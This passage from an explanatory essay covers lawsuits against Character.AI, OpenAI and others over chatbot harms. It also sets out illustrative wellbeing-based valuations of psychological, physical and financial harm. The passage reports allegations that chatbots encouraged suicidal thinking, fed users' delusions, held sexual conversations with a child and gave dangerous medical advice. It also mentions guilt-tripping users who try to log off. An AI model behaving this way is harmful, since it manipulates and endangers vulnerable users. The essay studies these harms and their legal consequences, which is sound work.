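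The judge ruled that the app counts as a product when a claim concerns its design, such as the absence of age checks, but not when it concerns ideas the characters expressed. She also held that the mother had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had released something that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. She allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold so early in the case that the chatbot's output was speech. The claims of failure to warn and deceptive practices also survived.

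The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress without permission to amend, for two reasons. First, Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous enough to support such a claim, and all of Setzer's interactions had taken place through his phone or other devices. Second, any outrageous conduct had been directed at Setzer, and his mother had not been present.

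The first reason would defeat nearly every distress claim of this kind against a chatbot company in Florida, since software can't touch anyone. Despite the ruling, the mother could have recovered damages for her grief through her surviving claims, because Florida's wrongful death law lets the parents of a dead child claim for their mental pain. If her son had lived but become severely depressed, she could not have used that law, and his own negligence claim would have had to get past Florida's version of the physical-impact rule.

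In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns against reading too much into early wins like this one. Goldman says they will encourage more lawsuits, but may give plaintiffs false hope or let plaintiffs' lawyers overwhelm the AI industry. The warning about false hope is sound, because the hardest issue, whether the chatbot caused the death, had yet to be decided.

### Settlements and bankruptcy

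In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements show that the companies preferred paying to going to trial, but the terms were not disclosed, so it is not known how much of the money was for distress. The settlements also set no precedent.

At least one of these cases did not involve a death. Two families filed the Texas suit in December 2024 over harm to an 11-year-old girl and a teenage boy who had harmed himself. The girl's mother alleged that the chatbot had exposed her daughter to sexual conversations for years. The girl's claim is almost entirely about psychological harm, so a distress claim can evidently lead to a settlement, at least when a child brings it alongside more serious claims.

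In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links the filing partly to the company's legal troubles. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report, describes a wave of claims that the app contributed to mental health problems and suicides.

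If a chatbot company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it automatically halt. People with unpaid claims then join its other ordinary creditors, who are paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family that received its settlement money months earlier can probably keep it, but one still waiting might get only a fraction of what it is owed. If $15 million remained for ordinary creditors with valid claims of $150 million, a user whose distress the court valued at $100,000 would receive $10,000, unless an insurer paid more.

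When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it planned to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to News Radio 1450 WILM's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Buyers in such sales usually try to take the assets free of old claims, which would leave users to share the proceeds. Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically protect Google, so claimants who also sued Google would still have a much richer defendant to pursue.

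Bankruptcy law may also give emotional distress less protection than other injuries. It requires "personal injury tort" claims to be tried in ordinary federal courts, where claimants can generally have a jury. Judges disagree about what the phrase covers, and some require a bodily injury or a serious psychiatric condition. Under that reading, a bankruptcy judge might instead value the claim of a user who had been miserable for months without a diagnosis.

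### State attorneys general

States are in a stronger position than private claimants because the halt on lawsuits generally doesn't stop them from enforcing laws that protect the public, though it limits their ability to collect money. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that on 14 October, a coalition including California, New York, Pennsylvania and Kentucky told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues".

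That document was a notice reserving the states' rights, not a lawsuit or a formal objection. In it, the states allege that the company marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment despite knowing they posed serious safety risks. A court does not endorse that allegation by allowing the notice.

States that sue under consumer law avoid many of the problems with valuing distress, because they can seek a penalty for each breach without proving how much any one user suffered. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta in a case about misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Such penalties can deter a company from harming people psychologically, but they usually go to the state, so the isolated woman would still receive nothing.

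### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped to isolate him from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use. Neither account is a court finding.

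Later suits included more kinds of harm. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven at once against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. The other three came from adults who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis:

- Jacob Irwin, from Wisconsin, alleged that ChatGPT had fed a delusion about a discovery in physics, and that he had needed long psychiatric treatment.
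- Hannah Madden, from North Carolina, alleged that it had encouraged spiritual delusions, and that she had lost her job and gone into debt.
- Allan Brooks, from Ontario, alleged that it had convinced him over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery.

Three of seven is a substantial share, but lawyers selected those seven cases and filed them together. There is no official count of chatbot suits by type of injury, and many of the other prominent suits concern deaths. In December 2025, for instance, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and himself.

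The three surviving users' complaints describe severe delusions, and in some cases hospital treatment or financial loss as well. These harms give a court a stronger basis for an award than a slow loss of friends would. The complaints also rely on product liability and consumer law, which may help them avoid some of the limited-duty rules. None is known to have produced an award. A ruling on Brooks's claim would be especially informative, because his case depends least on hospital treatment or bodily harm.

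The shortage of awards is poor evidence that such claims lack merit, because the claims began later than the first death cases, and most lawyers who work for a share of the winnings will prefer a client whose case can't fail on a limited-duty rule. With so few awards, nobody can say yet whether American courts will reject these claims.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The closest a jury has come to putting a dollar value on this kind of harm was in a social media case. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood, and said that compulsive use had worsened her depression and led to suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. Meta blamed other causes, including a troubled home life. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

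| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Sum owed | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The $3 million in compensation is the relevant figure, since punitive damages punish the defendant and don't measure the plaintiff's loss. At least one jury was willing to award a large sum for psychological harm from a digital product when nobody had died. The jurors also decided that the companies had contributed substantially to her illness even though she had other difficulties. Many chatbot users who sued would have to prove the same thing despite other difficulties in their own lives.

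K.G.M.'s award is only one result, from a case that the court chose as a test for many others. She had used the apps since she was a small child, so a jury might be less sympathetic to an adult who began talking to a chatbot at 35. To learn whether the sum gives distress full weight, researchers would have to compare it with what similar Los Angeles juries award for physical injuries that are equally bad for people's lives.

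The amount also depends on the state where the case is tried. California has no general cap on noneconomic damages outside medical malpractice. In Ohio, a cap would have reduced the $3 million to $250,000 if all of it had been for suffering.

The case succeeded by targeting the apps' design instead of the posts that K.G.M. saw, much as the *Garcia* ruling distinguished an app's design from its characters' ideas. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal. A higher court could overturn the verdict by rejecting that distinction, or by finding that the companies' design choices were protected speech, without deciding whether $3 million was too much for years of depression.

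## A worked comparison of psychological, physical and financial harm

Putting psychological, physical and financial harm on one scale means mixing measured figures with assumed ones, so all the totals below are illustrations, not estimates. They show which unknowns matter most, but a regulator can't use them to determine how much harm chatbots do.

### Physical harm from medical advice

The best-documented physical harm is a poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who replaced the chloride in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, the 60-year-old bought the chemical online and took it for three months before he went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Because the poisoning caused psychiatric symptoms, an analyst could reasonably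 count the case as either physical or psychological harm, but should not count it as both.

Other cases are still allegations. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a dangerous delay in treating a blood clot in his lungs. He says he asked ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure for months, and that it told him to rest in a recliner and seek help only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Two months earlier, a student's family had sued over a fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* nonetheless describes Winters's suit as reportedly the first of its kind.

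None of this gives a rate of injury. The closest figure comes from the British advice trial, where Luettgau and colleagues had to filter out a potentially harmful reply for roughly 1% of people. People who discussed their health were the most likely to follow the advice, at 73%. But most potentially harmful replies probably injure nobody.

### Money lost to scams and bad advice

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint, though a few very large losses may have raised the average. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the total and that the FBI thinks the true figures could be higher.

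The total includes scams that used cloned voices, forged documents and fake videos, with no separate figure for scams in which a chatbot talked to the victim. Romance scams are the closest category to AI companions. The FBI puts losses from all romance scams, with or without AI, at $929 million.

Bad financial advice is harder to find. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study that simulated people following two chatbots' advice over a lifetime. The advice was mostly sensible and moved people closer to what standard economic models recommend. Prompts from people who knew little about finance led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who knew more, a gap of about 4%. But both groups used a chatbot, so the gap is better seen as a missed benefit than as a loss the chatbot caused.

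Much of the harm from a scam is psychological. Which?'s *Scams and Subjective Wellbeing* used a crime survey of 17,186 people in England and Wales, 1,094 of whom had been victims of fraud. The victims' life satisfaction was 0.17 points lower than that of similar people. Victims who lost money lost about £600 on average, and the Treasury's formula for income, explained below, predicts that a loss that size lowers life satisfaction by only about 0.04 points. Unhappy people may be easier to scam, so fraud may not have caused the whole difference. If it did, refunding the £600 would make up for less than a quarter of the fall in life satisfaction.

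### One person at a time

The five cases below are invented, though the formulas for lost money and for death come from HM Treasury.

- Moderate depression for a year: in the American survey described earlier, people with moderate anxiety or depression rated their lives 1.34 points lower. The loss is 1.34 × 1 = 1.34 WELLBYs.
- A mild, lasting loss of social contact: someone who was "hardly ever" lonely is "occasionally" lonely for five years. The Treasury's guidance links that step to a difference of 0.7 points but warns that the cause is unclear, so this illustration halves it. The loss is 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 WELLBYs.
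- A lost leg: a chatbot tells someone with an infected foot to rest at home, and surgeons later amputate below the knee. Suppose life satisfaction falls by 2 points in the first year, then stays 0.16 points lower for 29 years, which is the difference for people with some problems walking. The loss is 2 + (0.16 × 29) = 6.64 WELLBYs.
- A £5,000 loss: the Treasury multiplies the change in the logarithm of income by 1.96. For someone who earns £30,673 and takes the whole loss in one year, the result is 1.96 × ln(25,673 ÷ 30,673) = −0.35, or a loss of 0.35 WELLBYs.
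- A death at 30, with 50 years left: the Treasury assumes that a healthy person's life satisfaction is 8, and that a life rated 1 is as bad as death. Each lost year therefore costs 7 WELLBYs, and the death costs 7 × 50 = 350.

Some of these results depend heavily on the figures used. Someone who earns £15,000 would lose about 0.79 WELLBYs from the same £5,000 loss. The person on £30,673 would lose about 2 WELLBYs from a £30,000 loss, roughly the average in the FBI's AI-related complaints, if they could spread it over ten years. In a small British survey that the Treasury cites, people put the point at which life is as bad as death at around 2. Using that figure would lower the loss from the death to 300 WELLBYs.

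The figures are also undiscounted, so a distant year counts as much as the present one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to discount future effects on life and health by 1.5% a year. That would cut the figure for the death to about 250 WELLBYs and the figure for the lost leg to about 5.7, but would barely change the other three.

### The same people under other measures

The next table, also illustrative, adds disability weights and English damages. The damages for depression and the lost leg are the brackets for pain and suffering, and apply only if the person could win a case.

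| Harm to one person | WELLBYs lost | Value at £13,000 each | DALYs lost | English damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate depression, 1 year | 1.34 | £17,420 | 0.40 | about £7,700–£25,200 |
| More loneliness, 5 years | 1.75 | £22,750 | 0 | None |
| Lost leg, 30 years | 6.64 | £86,320 | 1.17 | £129,440–£175,690 |
| £5,000 loss | 0.35 | £4,550 | 0 | £5,000 |
| Death at 30 | 350 | £4.55 million | 50 | Depends on who survives them |

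The lonely person's rank changes the most across the three measures. Five years of slightly greater loneliness is worse than a year of moderate depression in WELLBYs, but counts as zero in the other two measures. If a doctor diagnosed the same person with mild depression, which has a disability weight of 0.145, five years of it would amount to 0.73 DALYs, and the lonely person would again rank above the one with moderate depression.

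Death also changes rank, but only when harms are ranked by court damages. English law mainly compensates the people left behind, who can claim for lost financial support and a fixed bereavement payment, which was £15,120 in 2020. The death of a single adult with no dependants can therefore cost a defendant far less than the loss of a leg. Nobody concludes that the death matters less, which is a reason not to treat damages as a direct measure of how serious a harm is in law.

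Dividing damages by WELLBYs lost gives a rough test of whether psychological harm is discounted. At the middle of each bracket, a claimant gets about £12,300 per WELLBY for the depression and £23,000 for the lost leg. This apparent discount of nearly half could easily disappear, because the long-term effect of walking problems could be as large as half a point a year. That would raise the loss from the leg to 16.5 WELLBYs and reduce the damages to about £9,200 per WELLBY.

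The discount is much harder to explain away for severe, lasting illness. In the British data that compared people with themselves over time, the worst level of mental health lowered life satisfaction by 1.5 points. Over 30 years, that would be a loss of 45 WELLBYs, and the middle of the severe psychiatric bracket comes to £2,500 per WELLBY. Even if losing a leg were as bad as the worst level of physical functioning in the same data, at 0.9 points a year, its award would come to about £5,400 per WELLBY. The illness might not last 30 years, but the two rates would match only if it lasted about 14.

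### Ten million users

Now suppose that heavy use of AI companions lowers life satisfaction by 0.06 points, and that 10 million people are heavy users for a year:

0.06 × 10,000,000 × 1 = 600,000 WELLBYs

600,000 × £13,000 = £7.8 billion

The total would be £6 billion at the Treasury's low value for a WELLBY and £9.6 billion at its high value. Ten million is roughly the number of American adults who use chatbots for companionship, based on the 4% in Pew's survey, but many of them will be light users.

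The 0.06 is also an assumption. The largest indirect link that Zhang and colleagues found between early use and later well-being was 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.06 points if a standard deviation is 2 points. However, they measured well-being with a broad questionnaire about thriving, not with the life satisfaction question. Dupret, McGuire and colleagues (2024), in *Converting measures of mental health and wellbeing into WELLBYs*, give some support for converting between measures. They found that therapy and cash transfers each had similar effects, in standard deviations, on scales of distress and on measures of happiness or satisfaction. It is unknown whether the same is true of chatbots.

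The table shows how the illustration changes with the size and duration of the effect. The last row assumes that companions help slightly.

| Average effect | Lasts a month | Lasts a year | Lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.06 points | −50,000 WELLBYs (−£650 million) | −600,000 (−£7.8 billion) | −3 million (−£39 billion) |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain of 0.02 points | +17,000 (+£220 million) | +200,000 (+£2.6 billion) | +1 million (+£13 billion) |

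Existing studies don't rule out any of these rows. The plausible range from the British trial of relationship-seeking AI is 0.05 standard deviations either way. If that range applied to life satisfaction for a year, 10 million users could together gain or lose up to a million WELLBYs. A comparison between using a companion and not using one would be even less certain, because the trial compared two designs.

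For rare severe cases, suppose that companions push between 100 and 10,000 of the 10 million users into a crisis such as psychosis, and that each loses 3 points for a year. The loss would be 300 to 30,000 WELLBYs. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, about 1,000 of the 10 million users would die by suicide in a year anyway. If companions raised that number by 1% to 20%, they would cause 10 to 200 deaths, a loss of 3,500 to 70,000 WELLBYs. Together, the severe cases would account for 3,800 to 100,000 lost WELLBYs, worth roughly £50 million to £1.3 billion. The true figure could lie outside this range, and companions might even prevent more deaths than they cause.

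If the loss of 0.06 points is real and lasts a year, it adds up to at least six times the harm from all the severe cases combined. If it lasts a month, the severe cases could account for twice as much harm as the loss. At 2 WELLBYs per complaint, the AI-related frauds reported to the FBI would come to about 45,000 WELLBYs.

Severe cases at the top of their range would match an average loss of 0.01 points, or 0.005 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 600,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss that small. If the effect is instead either 0.06 points for a year or nothing, the two kinds of harm would be equal in expectation if there were a one-in-six chance that the effect is real. Someone who thinks the link between companion use and lower well-being is almost certainly a coincidence should therefore worry mainly about crises, while someone who gives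 even odds that the link is causal should worry more about the small average loss, as long as small losses add up.

### Counting each suicide once

A suicidal crisis can easily be counted twice in these sums. Surveys of users include people who are in crisis but alive, so a measured average of −0.06 would already include their losses. In the high case above, 10,000 people who each lose 3 points account for 0.003 of the 0.06. A grand total should therefore add only the deaths to the survey-based loss, which gives 670,000 WELLBYs instead of 700,000.

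Distress counts separately from a death, but only until the death occurs. Someone who loses 3 points for six months and then dies loses 1.5 WELLBYs to distress and 350 to the death. Adding the depression they might have had in later years would count those years twice. Likewise, the student's fatal overdose belongs under either physical harm or severe cases, not both.

The figure of 350 also depends on assuming that the person would have recovered and lived at 8 out of 10. If they had stayed at 5, the same method would give 200. That would make a depressed person's death count for less because they were depressed, which is a good reason to use the same figure for everyone.

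### Whether tiny losses add up

At these values, a loss of 0.06 points for 10 million people is as bad as about 1,700 deaths at age 30. Many people will find that absurd, because nobody would notice a loss that small.

In a well-known example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's. On this view, the small losses of people who use AI companions could never outweigh one death.

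The Treasury's method assumes the opposite. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* lists ease of use and consistency with the evidence on income among its reasons for a fixed price per point. Those practical reasons don't answer Scanlon's argument. The Treasury's main guidance also advises less confidence in measured changes to life satisfaction when the change in someone's life is marginal, so officials would have grounds to doubt the 0.06 figure even before multiplying it.

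Governments add up small risks. The Green Book bases its value for a prevented fatality on small changes in many people's risk of dying, and warns that leaving this value out would treat safety as worthless. But a one-in-a-million risk of death to each of 10 million people can be expected to kill ten of them, whereas a loss of 0.06 points would not ruin anybody's life if it really fell equally on everyone.

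The loss probably wouldn't be spread equally, though. People answer the life satisfaction question in whole numbers, so an average fall of 0.06 could mean that six people in 100 gave an answer one point lower, or that 2% of users lost 3 points each and nobody else lost anything. In the second case, the 600,000 WELLBYs would come from 200,000 people who each had more than twice the loss of moderate depression, and Scanlon's objection would have little force. A company could show which it is by publishing how many users got much worse as well as the average.

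Even equal losses can matter when they add up for the same people. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, but who together cause agony. If twenty products each took 0.06 points from the same person, that person would lose 1.2 points, nearly as much as from moderate depression. A regulator who dismissed each product's effect as too small would never deal with the total.

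How much this disagreement matters depends on what a regulator is choosing between. If money for preventing small losses would otherwise prevent suicides, preventing the suicides first is reasonable, even if the small losses add up to more. But suppose a rule against guilt-tripping users who try to log off would cost companies £2 per user, or £20 million for 10 million users. The rule would pay for itself if it saved 1,540 WELLBYs, or about 0.00015 points per user. The costs are as thinly spread as the benefits, so nobody has a complaint like the technician's, and there is no good reason to add up one and not the other.
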